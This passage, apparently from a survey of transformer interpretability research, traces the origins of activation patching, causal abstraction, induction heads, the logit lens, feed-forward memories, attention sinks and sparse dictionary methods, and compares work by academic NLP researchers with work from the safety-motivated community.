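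They want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it were wrong. Elazar and colleagues did much of this in 2020, though not in a dedicated section, when they described the limits of their projection method and tested it for unintended damage.

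## Where did activation patching come from?

The safety-motivated community took up activation patching from 2022, but NLP researchers had already published two forms of it in 2020. One came from statistics and measured how much a component contributes to a behaviour. The other tested whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Both replace an activation with the value it takes when the model runs on another text, whereas Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to get the new value.

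### Direct and indirect effects

The statistical method is causal mediation analysis. Judea Pearl, who set out its main definitions in 2001, used the example of a drug that gives some patients headaches. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on their health and an indirect effect through the aspirin, the mediator.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, applied this idea to language models. The prompt corresponds to the drug, the prediction to the patient's health, and a neuron or attention head to the aspirin. If y is some measure of the prediction, the three effects of changing the prompt are:

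- total effect = y(changed prompt) − y(normal prompt)
- indirect effect = y(normal prompt, with the component's value from the changed run) − y(normal prompt)
- direct effect = y(changed prompt, with the component's value from the normal run) − y(normal prompt)

Measuring the indirect effect takes one activation patch. Suppose the normal prompt is "The keys to the cabinet", the changed prompt is "The key to the cabinet", and the component is one attention head's output at "cabinet". With invented probabilities, the three runs might look like this:

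| Run | P(are) | P(is) | y = P(are) − P(is) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Changed | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.50 |
| Patched: normal prompt, head's output from the changed run | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The total effect is −0.50 − 0.50 = −1.00, and the head's indirect effect is 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30. By this measure, 30% of the total effect passes through the head. Measuring the direct effect takes a fourth run, and the result may not equal the remaining 70%. If that run gave y = −0.30, the direct effect would be −0.80, and the direct and indirect effects would add up to −1.10. They have to add up to the total effect in a linear model, but not in a transformer, because it is nonlinear.

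Papers differ in the sign of these effects, and also in the measure. Vig and colleagues divided the probability of the word that the model originally disfavoured by that of the word it favoured, then calculated:

effect = new ratio / original ratio − 1

An effect is now positive if it pushes the model away from its original choice. In the example, the ratio P(is)/P(are) is 0.17 in the normal run, 6 in the changed run and 0.56 in the patched run. The total effect becomes 35 and the indirect effect 2.3, so the head seems to account for less than 7% of the total effect. If the effects were measured with the logarithm of the ratio, its share would be 34%. Such a percentage means little unless the reader knows the measure. Vig and colleagues acknowledge that a plain difference is closer to Pearl's approach, and say they used proportions because the ratios varied so much between prompts.

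A researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, copying the head's output from the normal run into the changed one and checking whether "are" recovers. In *Attribution Patching* (2023), Nanda explains why the two directions can give different results. If two heads are interchangeable, like the components in the tiny network of Méloux and colleagues, corrupting one leaves "are" in place, while restoring one brings it back. If the model needs both heads, corrupting either one loses "are", and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. Corrupting a component therefore tests whether it is necessary, and restoring it tests whether it is sufficient.

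In medicine, nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug, so researchers need assumptions to estimate its effects from groups of patients. With a language model, researchers can run the same prompt with and without an intervention and calculate the effects exactly.

### Gender bias and agreement in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues used the method to study gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "she" a probability of 22.4% and "he" 3.1%. Replacing "nurse" with "man" changed these probabilities to 2.4% and 31.5%, a total effect of about 93 by their formula. Over 2,873 prompts about different professions, the total effect averaged 112 for the small version of GPT-2 and 0.12 for the same network with random weights, so almost all of the effect came from training.

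Vig and colleagues then patched neurons at the position of the profession. In the small GPT-2, patching about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as patching all of them, and more than half of those were in the word vectors or the first layer. But when they patched neurons one at a time, the effects added up to only 4.0, compared with 112.3 when they patched all the neurons together. They concluded that the neurons reinforce one another.

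Part of this gap could come from using ratios. If ten neurons each multiplied the ratio by 1.6, without interacting in any special way, their separate effects would be 0.6 each, or 6 in total, while their joint effect would be 1.6¹⁰ − 1, or about 109. Vig and colleagues report, however, that their findings held under other measures.

For attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, while "was screaming" suggests that she is the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and patched each head's attention weights, which changed how much the head attended to each word but not the vectors it could read. Patching ten of the small GPT-2's 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them, and the first six that their search selected were all in layers 4 and 5. The heads' separate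 effects added up to nearly their joint effect, unlike those of the neurons. One of the three strongest heads attended directly to the person who fitted the stereotype. Vig had already linked that head to coreference in 2019 by looking at its attention patterns, and patching added causal evidence that it mattered.

The main findings also held in two other models that predict text in sequence. Results for BERT and two related models were mixed, and in the larger BERT they depended on how the researchers scored multi-word answers.

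Finlayson and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the gender study, used the same formulas to study subject-verb agreement. They swapped singular and plural subjects in six types of sentence, with 300 prompts for each. When the verb came straight after the subject, the total effects were between 1,000 and 5,000, compared with less than 250 in the gender study. Larger effects are to be expected, since grammatical text almost always follows the agreement rule. An adverb before the verb increased the effect, possibly because it signals that a verb is coming. A phrase with another noun, like "to the cabinet", reduced it.

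The indirect effects were the evidence for GPT-2's two agreement mechanisms. When the subject and verb were adjacent, the effects of the strongest neurons kept growing towards the last layers. When anything separated them, even a single adverb, the effects peaked in the upper-middle layers and fell to zero by the last layer. XLNet, a model trained to predict words in many different orders, showed only the second pattern. These results show which layers matter in each case, but not what the neurons compute. The single head in the example above is a simplification, since Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent pattern for heads. They suggested patching groups of heads and neurons instead.

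### Testing a proposed algorithm

Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, presented at BlackboxNLP, used swaps to test whether BERT follows a particular algorithm. Their task was to decide whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word. "Dance" implies "move", because all dancing is movement, but "not" reverses this, so "not move" implies "not dance". A short algorithm solves every case:

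1. Compare the two words and record which has the broader meaning.
2. If the sentences contain "not", reverse the recorded relation.
3. Give the answer that follows from the result.

A BERT model trained on a standard inference dataset got 94.4% of the pairs without "not" right, but only 2.2% of the pairs with "not", as though it ignored the word. After further training on sentences with "not", it got 90.0% right on pairs whose words had not appeared with "not" in that training. Geiger and colleagues considered this result weak evidence about the algorithm. Probes also suggested that BERT stored the relation from step 1, but could not show that BERT used it.

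They therefore used an interchange intervention, which swaps part of the network's activations and compares the result with that of the same swap in the algorithm. For example, "The three children are not holding plants" implies "The three children are not holding flowers". Because of "not", the implication holds even though "plants" is the broader word. In a second pair, without "not", "flowers" comes first and "plants" second. The first sentence again implies the second, but step 1 records the opposite relation.

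Suppose a researcher copies some activations from the run on the second pair into the run on the first. If those activations hold the relation from step 1, BERT should still apply "not" to it and change its answer to "does not imply". If they hold the final answer, BERT should keep answering "implies", since that was the answer in both runs. The swap can therefore distinguish an intermediate step from the final answer, even though BERT answered both pairs correctly.

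BERT behaved as the algorithm predicted on large subsets of the examples but not on all of them, which is why the title has models "partially embed" the theory.

The theory behind this test is causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables corresponds to some part of the network, and changing a variable always affects the answer in the same way as changing the corresponding part. Researchers often measure how close a network comes to this with interchange intervention accuracy:

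accuracy = swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree / all swaps tested

For subject-verb agreement, the normal prompt could be "The keys to the cabinet" and the other prompt "The key to the cabinets". If the swapped activations hold the subject's number, the model should now predict "is". If they hold the number of the most recent noun, it should predict "are". With only two possible answers, a network could often match the algorithm by chance, so the score also needs to be compared with a baseline.

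Geiger, Lu, Icard and Potts developed the theory in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) and applied it to inferences between sentences containing several quantifiers, such as "every" and "some". They found that a BERT model matched parts of their proposed algorithm, but they found no such structure in a simpler network.

Mediation analysis and interchange interventions use the same operation for different purposes. Researchers can use mediation analysis to find an important attention head before they have a theory of what it does, but they need a theory to run an interchange intervention, which can show that the theory is wrong.

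### Causal tracing and path patching

The 2022 paper that introduced ROME, by Meng, Bau, Andonian and Belinkov, used a form of patching called causal tracing to locate facts in GPT models. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, it works as follows:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Eiffel Tower", so that it no longer predicts "Paris".
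3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one activation to its saved value, and measure how much of the probability of "Paris" returns.

indirect effect = P(Paris) with noise and one activation restored − P(Paris) with noise

The effect is positive when the activation helps to recover the fact. Meng and colleagues cited Pearl and the gender study for mediation analysis, but they applied the method to facts and used noise instead of a second prompt. They found large effects in the model's middle feed-forward layers, at the last token of the subject. ROME edits the weights of one such layer.

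With noise, the researcher doesn't need a second prompt of the same length. But Nanda warns in *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* that noise may push the model into states that never occur in normal use. A second prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", also keeps more of the context the same, because both subjects are famous landmarks and both prompts should be completed with a city. The patch then mainly affects which city the model names.

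The choice of measure also affects the results of patching. Meng and colleagues measured probabilities, and restored feed-forward or attention layers in groups of ten. Nanda suspects they needed such large groups because probabilities can hide the contribution of a single component. A patch that raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.01% to 1% covers half the distance to certainty on a logarithmic scale, but the change would be barely visible on a graph of probabilities. Nanda prefers to measure the difference between the model's scores for two possible answers, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities.

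Later in 2022, Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used patching to trace a whole circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*. Their prompts resembled "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the small GPT-2 completes with "Mary", the indirect object. The circuit has 26 attention heads, which Wang and colleagues sorted into seven classes. In outline, it works like this:

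1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before.
2. Other heads carry this information to the final word, "to".
3. The name mover heads, which would otherwise attend to both names, now attend mainly to "Mary" and raise its score.

To find the connections between heads, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. An ordinary patch on head A affects every later component that reads A's output. Path patching changes only what a chosen component B receives from A. In its simplest form:

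new input to B = old input to B − A's output in this run + A's output in the other run

This works because the residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can replace one term without changing the others. Wang and colleagues' version also included routes from A to B through the feed-forward layers in between. Vig and colleagues had recommended studying effects along specific paths as a next step, citing work on causality from 2005. Wang and colleagues did this in detail, describing which heads matter and how they work together.

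Some of their findings make patching results harder to interpret. When they disabled a name mover head, backup heads that had contributed little took over its function. A head can therefore look unimportant when patched, because other heads compensate for it. Some other heads consistently pushed the model towards "John", the wrong answer.

Nanda accepts the criticism that the task was unusually easy to analyse. It has two clear answers and a logical solution, and researchers can generate its prompts from templates. The study also didn't examine these heads on ordinary text, where they may do other things.

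Earlier circuits researchers had mostly tried to read algorithms from the weights, whereas Wang and colleagues used patching. Nanda still thought reading the weights gave the best evidence, but expected patching to scale better to real models. By adopting patching, the safety-motivated community moved closer to the methods that Vig and Finlayson had used.

### Causal scrubbing and attribution patching

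Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research presented in 2022, tests a complete explanation of a behaviour. The explanation must specify which components matter and which properties of the input each one depends on. The researcher then replaces everything that, according to the explanation, should make no difference.

Suppose someone claims that a head matters for agreement only because it carries the subject's number. To test this on "The keys to the cabinet", a researcher can replace the head's output with its output from any other prompt with a plural subject, such as "The dogs near the tree". The researcher can also replace the outputs of components considered irrelevant under the explanation with their outputs from random prompts. If the model still predicts "are" about as well as before, the explanation passes the test. The score is the share of the model's original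 performance that remains after these replacements.

Causal scrubbing is close to the work on causal abstraction, since both swap activations to test a claim about what those activations represent. In the interchange example above, the two inputs differed in the variable of interest, and the algorithm implied that the swap should change the answer. Causal scrubbing swaps activations between inputs that agree on the variable, so the answer should stay the same. Chan and colleagues added a general procedure for simultaneously making as many of these swaps as an explanation allows.

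Attribution patching addresses the cost of patching. An ordinary patch needs a separate run of the model for each activation. Nanda's method estimates the effects of all the patches from two ordinary runs and one calculation of gradients:

estimated effect ≈ (activation in the other run − activation in this run) · gradient of y

The formula multiplies each number in the difference by the matching number in the gradient and adds up the results. Nanda estimated that doing this for every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in the largest GPT-2 would be about 30,000 times faster than ordinary patching.

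The estimate assumes that y changes at a constant rate between the two values. In a test on the indirect object circuit, it was close to the real effects for most layers and individual heads, but poor for the whole residual stream and the first feed-forward layer. It can also miss a large effect. If an attention weight starts near zero, a small change may do almost nothing, so the gradient is close to zero even when the full patch would raise the weight to nearly one. Nanda recommended using the method to find candidates and then checking them with real patches.

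The project began at Anthropic in February and March 2022, after Chris Olah suggested looking at gradient-based approximations. Nanda knew of no earlier work that used gradients to approximate a swap between two specific prompts.

### Who was first?

In the 2022 guide, Nanda called activation patching "a technique introduced in the ROME paper". Saphra and Wiegreffe correct this in a footnote, naming Vig et al. and Geiger et al. as the first to apply the technique to neural networks.

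The dates support them, since both papers appeared in April 2020, almost two years before ROME. Geiger and colleagues also cited the gender study, so the two approaches were not completely separate. Vig and colleagues did not present their study as the first causal work on language models, and discussed Giulianelli's interventions and amnesic probing as related research. Their narrower claim was that nobody had yet used mediation analysis to interpret deep language models. They traced the general idea of direct and indirect effects to statistical work from 1992.

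Nanda had corrected the record before Saphra and Wiegreffe wrote their history. In the related-work section of *Attribution Patching*, he describes the gender study as the earliest such work he had seen, notes that it drew on Pearl, and says he first came across the idea in the ROME paper. He also credits Wang and colleagues with refining the technique, and describes causal scrubbing as an extension of their work.

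The guide's mistake is therefore poor evidence that the safety-motivated community reinvented patching independently. Nanda learned it from ROME, which cited the earlier research and shared an author, Yonatan Belinkov, with the gender and agreement studies. But a newcomer who relied on the guide would have had no reason to look for work from before 2022 and would have missed two years of results on the same kind of model.

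The later papers still made important contributions. Vig and colleagues identified which heads and neurons carried an effect, and Wang and colleagues also showed which heads passed information to which others. Nanda's approximation made it practical to search much larger models.

### Can a patch create the effect it measures?

By 2023, researchers from both traditions were patching directions within an activation rather than whole activations. Geiger and colleagues had developed a method that searches for the directions that best match a variable in an algorithm. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued that such a search can find a direction that the model does not normally use.

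For example, suppose a tiny network has two activations, a and b. The first is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, but no later part of the network uses it. The second strongly influences the verb, but is always 0 on these prompts. So neither activation makes the verb depend on whether the subject is singular or plural.

For a plural subject the activations are (1, 0), and for a singular one (0, 0). Patching both from the plural run into the singular run gives (1, 0), and the verb doesn't change, because b is still 0. Now suppose the researcher patches only along the diagonal direction, v = (1, 1)/√2. The difference between the two runs is (1, 0), and the part of it that lies along v is:

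((1, 0) · v)v = (1/√2)v = (0.5, 0.5)

Adding this to the singular run gives (0.5, 0.5). This switches on b, so the model now favours the plural verb. A researcher might conclude that the diagonal direction stores the subject's number, although the patch has combined a signal the network doesn't use with a normally idle pathway.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda found examples of this in the indirect object task and factual recall. One warning sign, also seen in the tiny network, is that patching part of an activation has a much larger effect than patching all of it.

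In a 2024 reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues objected to the definition of an illusion by showing that explanations most researchers would accept can also meet it. A direction that a network really uses may still include some part that later layers ignore. They also argued that the illusions found in practice came from the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated the method, but they agreed that the examples had been useful to the field.

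Both sides accept that these patches change the output, but they disagree about when such a change shows how the network normally works. Lin and Liu later asked researchers to disclose this kind of assumption. Researchers can catch a false explanation more easily if they compare the result with a patch of the whole activation and test the same direction on new prompts.

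## Which findings about attention heads and feed-forward layers were made twice?

Earlier and later work overlapped on activation patching, and also on three findings about the parts of a transformer: some attention heads work in pairs, predictions are readable before the last layer, and some heads give most of their attention to tokens with little meaning.

### From catalogues of heads to induction heads

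BERT-era studies had sorted attention heads by what they attend to. Elhage and colleagues tried to infer what a head does from its weights.

Standard descriptions of a head use four matrices, called query, key, value and output. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that these only ever act in pairs, so two products describe the whole head:

W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K (where the head looks)

W_OV = W_O W_V (what it copies)

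If xᵢ and xⱼ are the vectors at two positions, the head at position i gives position j a score of xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ. A function called softmax turns these scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. The head then computes:

output at i = sum over j of (attention weight from i to j) × W_OV xⱼ

In a model without feed-forward layers, softmax is the only non-linear step apart from normalisation. A researcher who holds the attention weights fixed can therefore multiply out the matrices and split the final scores into separate paths, each from an input token to a prediction.

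This separation explains some odd errors in one-layer models. Suppose a head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". At "in" and at "at", it attends to "keep" and copies the same information, which raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay" each time, so it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights.

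With two layers, heads can also build on one another. A head in the second layer reads vectors that the first layer has already changed, and these changes can affect its queries, its keys or its values. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, depend on changed keys. Given "A B … A", the process runs as follows:

1. At "B", a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and adds a record of "A" to the vector.
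2. At the second "A", the induction head's W_QK compares the current token with the record at each earlier position. "B" has a record of "A", so it gets a high attention weight.
3. The induction head's W_OV copies "B", which raises the score of "B" as the next token.

One layer isn't enough for this, because a head's score for "B" would depend only on "B" and the current "A", not on the token before "B". Elhage and colleagues also ran their two-layer model on random tokens repeated three times. Its induction heads still attended to the right places, so they can't have been relying on word pairs memorised in training.

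The original account of that model was too simple. Olah later reported that a software bug had hidden some connections between heads. The corrected analysis showed that two of the induction heads also used the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested the account in similar models by replacing attention scores with idealised rules. A rule that always attended to the previous token recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the first-layer head. A simple matching rule for the induction head recovered about 65%, and allowing two-token matches recovered another 10%.

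### How much do induction heads explain?

In March 2022 Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic made a much larger claim in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, by which they meant that a model predicts better as it reads more of a text. They measured it like this:

in-context learning score = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

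Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. They studied 34 models and found several kinds of evidence:

- **Timing:** In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed in one short period early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. The score rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 in the same period and then stayed level. One-layer models formed no induction heads, and their score stayed low.
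- **A changed design:** Olsson and colleagues mixed each token's key with the key of the token before it, so that a single layer could form induction heads. One-layer models then showed the sudden improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier.
- **Removal:** In small models without feed-forward layers, switching off induction heads removed almost all in-context learning.
- **Flexibility:** In a model with 13 billion parameters, some heads that copied random sequences also did more abstract matching. One attended to the corresponding words in English, French and German versions of a sentence.

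The change in design is an intervention, since the new key was:

key used at j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j−1

Each head learned its own value of s, between 0 and 1. If in-context learning had depended on some other benefit of a second layer, this small change should not have produced it in one-layer models.

Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. They ran no removal experiments on these models and had at most 15 snapshots of each one's training. Other mechanisms that combine heads across layers could have formed in the same period. A two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model also had about the same score on their measure, because large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Explaining the score would therefore leave out much of what large models do better with a prompt.

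Later experiments have strengthened the case that induction heads matter for particular tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to guessing on artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but still beat chance, and removing the same number of other heads had little effect. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) mathematically analysed the training of a modified transformer on a minimal task. They found that the time until an induction head appeared grew with the square of the context length.

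Earlier studies had already described part of this circuit. Clark and colleagues had found four heads in BERT that gave over half of their attention to the previous token, and Voita and colleagues had found positional heads in translation models that did something similar. Olsson and colleagues cite both studies and treat previous-token heads as widely accepted. But neither earlier study explained what a later head might do with the information, and the attention pattern of a previous-token head alone gives no reason to connect it with repeated text.

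The work on induction heads therefore extends BERT-era research. It added the link between two heads, an explanation of that link in terms of weights, and a study of when it forms. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that they had benefited from earlier studies of attention heads, and said the main difference was in their goals. They wanted to explain the mechanism end to end, whereas earlier researchers had mostly described attention patterns.

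### Reading a prediction before the last layer

A transformer makes its prediction by comparing its final vector with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. These vectors are the rows of a matrix, E. In August 2020 a user of the forum LessWrong called nostalgebraist tried the same comparison on the middle layers of GPT-2. The post, *interpreting GPT*, named the method the logit lens, after the scores, or logits, that the comparison produces:

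prediction at layer ℓ = softmax(E · vector at layer ℓ)

The post normalised the vector first, as GPT-2 does. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the earliest predictions were often nonsense, but by the middle layers the model's final prediction was usually among the top candidates. For example, the intermediate predictions after "GPT-3, an" included "enormous" and "massive". The later layers seemed to refine an earlier prediction.

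Nothing in a transformer guarantees that this will work. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still produce the same output, but the lens would show nonsense. Nostalgebraist suggested two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this: each layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it, and training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few large ones.

Four months later, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, applied the same formula to a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. In about a third of cases, the model's final prediction was already the top candidate in the lowest few layers, and the share rose quickly from layer 10. The paper's reference list does not include the LessWrong post.

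The same idea appeared twice, probably independently. Researchers later credited the version from their own community. Elhage and colleagues credited nostalgebraist with the idea in 2021. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the same projection and credited the 2020 paper.

The lens does not work equally well on every model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. In a version of GPT-Neo with 2.7 billion parameters, nothing before layer 21 was readable in the paper's main example. One reason is representational drift, meaning that a model can represent the same feature differently at different layers. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a small translation for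 each layer:

prediction at layer ℓ = softmax(E · (Aℓ × vector at layer ℓ + bℓ))

Training adjusts Aℓ and bℓ to make this prediction match the model's final output (again with a normalisation step before E). The result is easier to read, but the translation is a kind of probe, so it may extract information that the later layers don't use.

Nostalgebraist had warned that the lens shows only some of the information in a vector. In one example from the post, a text repeated the phrase "when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word became the top prediction only in the very last layers. Nostalgebraist was surprised that the model didn't simply continue the repetition, which is roughly what induction heads do. The lens could show the layer at which the answer appeared, but not which heads were responsible.

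### Feed-forward layers as memories

Geva and colleagues mainly wanted to explain feed-forward layers, which contain about two thirds of a transformer's weights but had received far less attention than heads. Leaving out constant terms, they rewrote such a layer as a sum over its neurons:

feed-forward output = sum over i of f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the input vector and f is the layer's non-linear function. The key kᵢ comes from the layer's first matrix, and the value vᵢ comes from the second. If x is similar to kᵢ, the neuron becomes active and adds more of vᵢ to the output.

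According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), the inventors of the transformer had already noted in 2017 that feed-forward layers resemble key-value memories. Geva and colleagues cited a similar observation from 2019 and presented their contribution as finding out what the memories contain.

To study the keys, they sampled 160 of the model's 65,536 neurons and collected the 25 training texts that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students found at least one pattern for every key, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the texts. In the lower layers, the texts often shared their last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they were more likely to share a topic, such as television shows.

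They then read each value as a prediction, using softmax(E · vᵢ). One value's top prediction was "part", and 92% of the texts that most activated its key continued with that word, such as "owing in large part". Such matches were rare. In the upper layers, the value's top word matched the word that followed the text that most activated the key in at most 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% for a random word. In the lower ten layers, the rate was close to zero. Geva and colleagues suggested that the lower layers might represent words differently, the same problem that later limited the logit lens.

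Single neurons also did not usually decide a layer's prediction. Hundreds were active at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction matched none of its individual neurons' top predictions.

The 2022 paper explained how a layer can combine so many contributions. If eᵤ is the row of E for word u, and mᵢ is the neuron's activation, then adding one neuron's output changes the word's probability as follows:

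new probability of u ∝ old probability of u × exp(mᵢ eᵤ · vᵢ)

A neuron therefore raises some words and lowers others, relative to the rest of the vocabulary. Annotators looked at the 30 words that each sampled value raised most. In GPT-2, 37% of these words belonged to a recognisable group, such as drinks or relative pronouns, compared with 16% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1% did, compared with 22.7% for random vectors. Many words fitted no group, but the annotators judged them without context and may have missed some that did.

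Geva and colleagues also found that feed-forward layers worked mostly by promoting likely words. Two years earlier, they had speculated that a layer might instead rule out the model's current top prediction. When they increased the weight of ten values in GPT-2, the toxicity of its text fell by almost half.

This work and the logit lens both use E to turn vectors into words, but the lens shows the state of a prediction at each layer, while the memory account identifies parts of the network that change it. A year after the first Geva paper, Elhage and colleagues still left feed-forward layers out of the models they studied. But an appendix to their paper describes multiplying a layer's output weights by the matrix the models use for predictions, to find each neuron's effect on the scores. Geva and colleagues had used the same calculation to read their values, although Elhage and colleagues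 presented it as an approach to take once they had found neurons they could interpret.

The 2022 paper cites Elhage and colleagues for the view of the residual stream as information that successive layers update. By then, ideas were also moving from the safety-motivated community to the NLP analysis community. The memory account remains in use in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which starts from the same sum over neurons.

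### Attention that does little

Each text in BERT's input ends with a separator token. Clark and colleagues found that over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to these tokens. If attention were spread evenly over the inputs in their study, a token that appeared twice would receive about 1/64 of the total.

Clark and colleagues suspected that a head attends to the separator when its function doesn't apply. In a head that links direct objects to their verbs, for example, words other than nouns attended mostly to the separator. Another possible explanation was that the separator collects information about the whole text for other heads to read. Heads at the separator should then attend widely, but they gave more than 90% of their attention to the separators themselves.

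They checked this with gradients. From layer 5 onwards, slightly changing the attention to separators had very little effect on BERT's loss. This fits how attention works, since a head's weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues also found in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) that the vectors BERT's heads copy from special tokens tend to be short, so a large attention weight can still contribute little to the output.

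Decoder-only models show the same behaviour, usually at the first token, because every later position can attend to it. Elhage and colleagues had already noticed in 2021 that when induction heads found no earlier match, they attended to a special token at the start and did nothing. To avoid being misled, Elhage and colleagues scaled the attention weights by the length of the copied vectors, an approach they credited to recent work by Kobayashi and colleagues.

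The phenomenon became widely known as the attention sink after Xiao, Tian and colleagues published *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). A model can save memory and computation on very long texts by storing only the most recent tokens, but they found that its predictions became far worse as soon as the first tokens were dropped. They measured this by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. For a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, perplexity was 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing the first four with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position mattered much more than their meaning.

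This can be consistent with Clark and colleagues' finding that changes in attention to separators barely mattered, because changing one weight slightly is very different from removing the token. Suppose a sink receives 0.9 of a head's attention, and all the other tokens share 0.1. Removing the sink makes each remaining weight ten times larger, because the weights have to add up to one. A head that had been adding almost nothing now adds a large and irrelevant vector. The model can therefore depend on having a sink even if the sink's own content is unimportant.

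The work on attention sinks therefore largely repeats the BERT finding in another kind of model, with a stronger intervention and a useful application. The divide between mechanistic interpretability and academic NLP doesn't explain the repetition, because Xiao and colleagues were working on efficiency rather than interpretability or safety.

### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Other research connects these attention patterns to unusually large numbers inside the model. In *BERT Busters* (2021), Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues found that the same few dimensions of BERT's vectors had extreme normalisation weights throughout the network. Disabling these outlier dimensions badly damaged BERT's predictions, although the model can usually lose many weights without much harm. They found similar effects in other encoders and in GPT-2.

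Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) confirmed this in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency*. Disabling 48 of the smaller BERT's 110 million parameters lowered its accuracy on a standard inference task by nearly 30%. The size of the activations in the outlier dimensions correlated with how common a token was in the training data. These dimensions also helped produce the strong attention to special tokens that Clark and colleagues had described.

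In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Sun, Chen and colleagues reported a related effect in newer models. A handful of activations could be 100,000 times larger than typical ones. They usually occurred at the first token or at certain separators, and attention concentrated on the same tokens. In a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, setting four of these activations to zero destroyed the model's performance. Setting them to their average values had almost no effect, so performance depended on the activations being large but not on their varying with the text.

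Sun and colleagues concluded that massive activations act as constant terms in the attention calculation. They tested this by training a GPT-2 model in which every head had an extra learned key and value. The massive activations no longer appeared, presumably because attending to the extra key gave the heads another way to leave the model's computation unchanged.

They cited Clark and colleagues on separators and Kovaleva and colleagues on outliers, and they distinguished outlier dimensions from massive activations. An outlier dimension is large for many tokens, while a massive activation is a single number at one of a few tokens. Their paper extends the earlier work by explaining how the extreme values and the attention pattern are related in decoder-only models.

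Outlier dimensions can also give a model a sensible default guess, which is a different function from giving an idle head somewhere to attend. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, presented by Macocco, Graichen and colleagues at BlackboxNLP in 2025, examines last-layer dimensions that have extreme values for most inputs. In many recent models, these dimensions raise the scores of frequent words, and other dimensions counteract them when a frequent word would be wrong. Puccetti and colleagues had linked outliers to the frequency of the tokens a model reads, whereas this study links them to the frequency of the tokens it predicts.

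## How new were sparse features and steering vectors?

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers look for meaningful directions in a model's activations instead. Two techniques that use directions spread quickly in the safety-motivated community from 2023. Sparse autoencoders find directions, and steering vectors are directions that a researcher adds to the activations to change what the model writes. Earlier forms of both existed in academic NLP, mostly for word vectors, which give each word one list of numbers regardless of context.

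### The objective

The sparse methods all assume that a vector x is roughly a weighted sum of a few directions from a large set, called a dictionary:

x ≈ c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₘfₘ

Here the f's are the directions and the c's are their weights, most of which should be zero. Training looks for directions and weights that minimise:

‖x − (c₁f₁ + … + cₘfₘ)‖² + λ(|c₁| + … + |cₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, and a larger λ leaves fewer weights above zero.

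Suppose x = (3, 4), and the dictionary contains f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0, 1) and f₃ = (0.6, 0.8). Both 3f₁ + 4f₂ and 5f₃ reproduce x exactly. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7 for the first and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the second, so the objective is lower for the single direction. The best solution is 4.95f₃, which gives an objective of 0.4975, because shrinking the weight slightly reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error.

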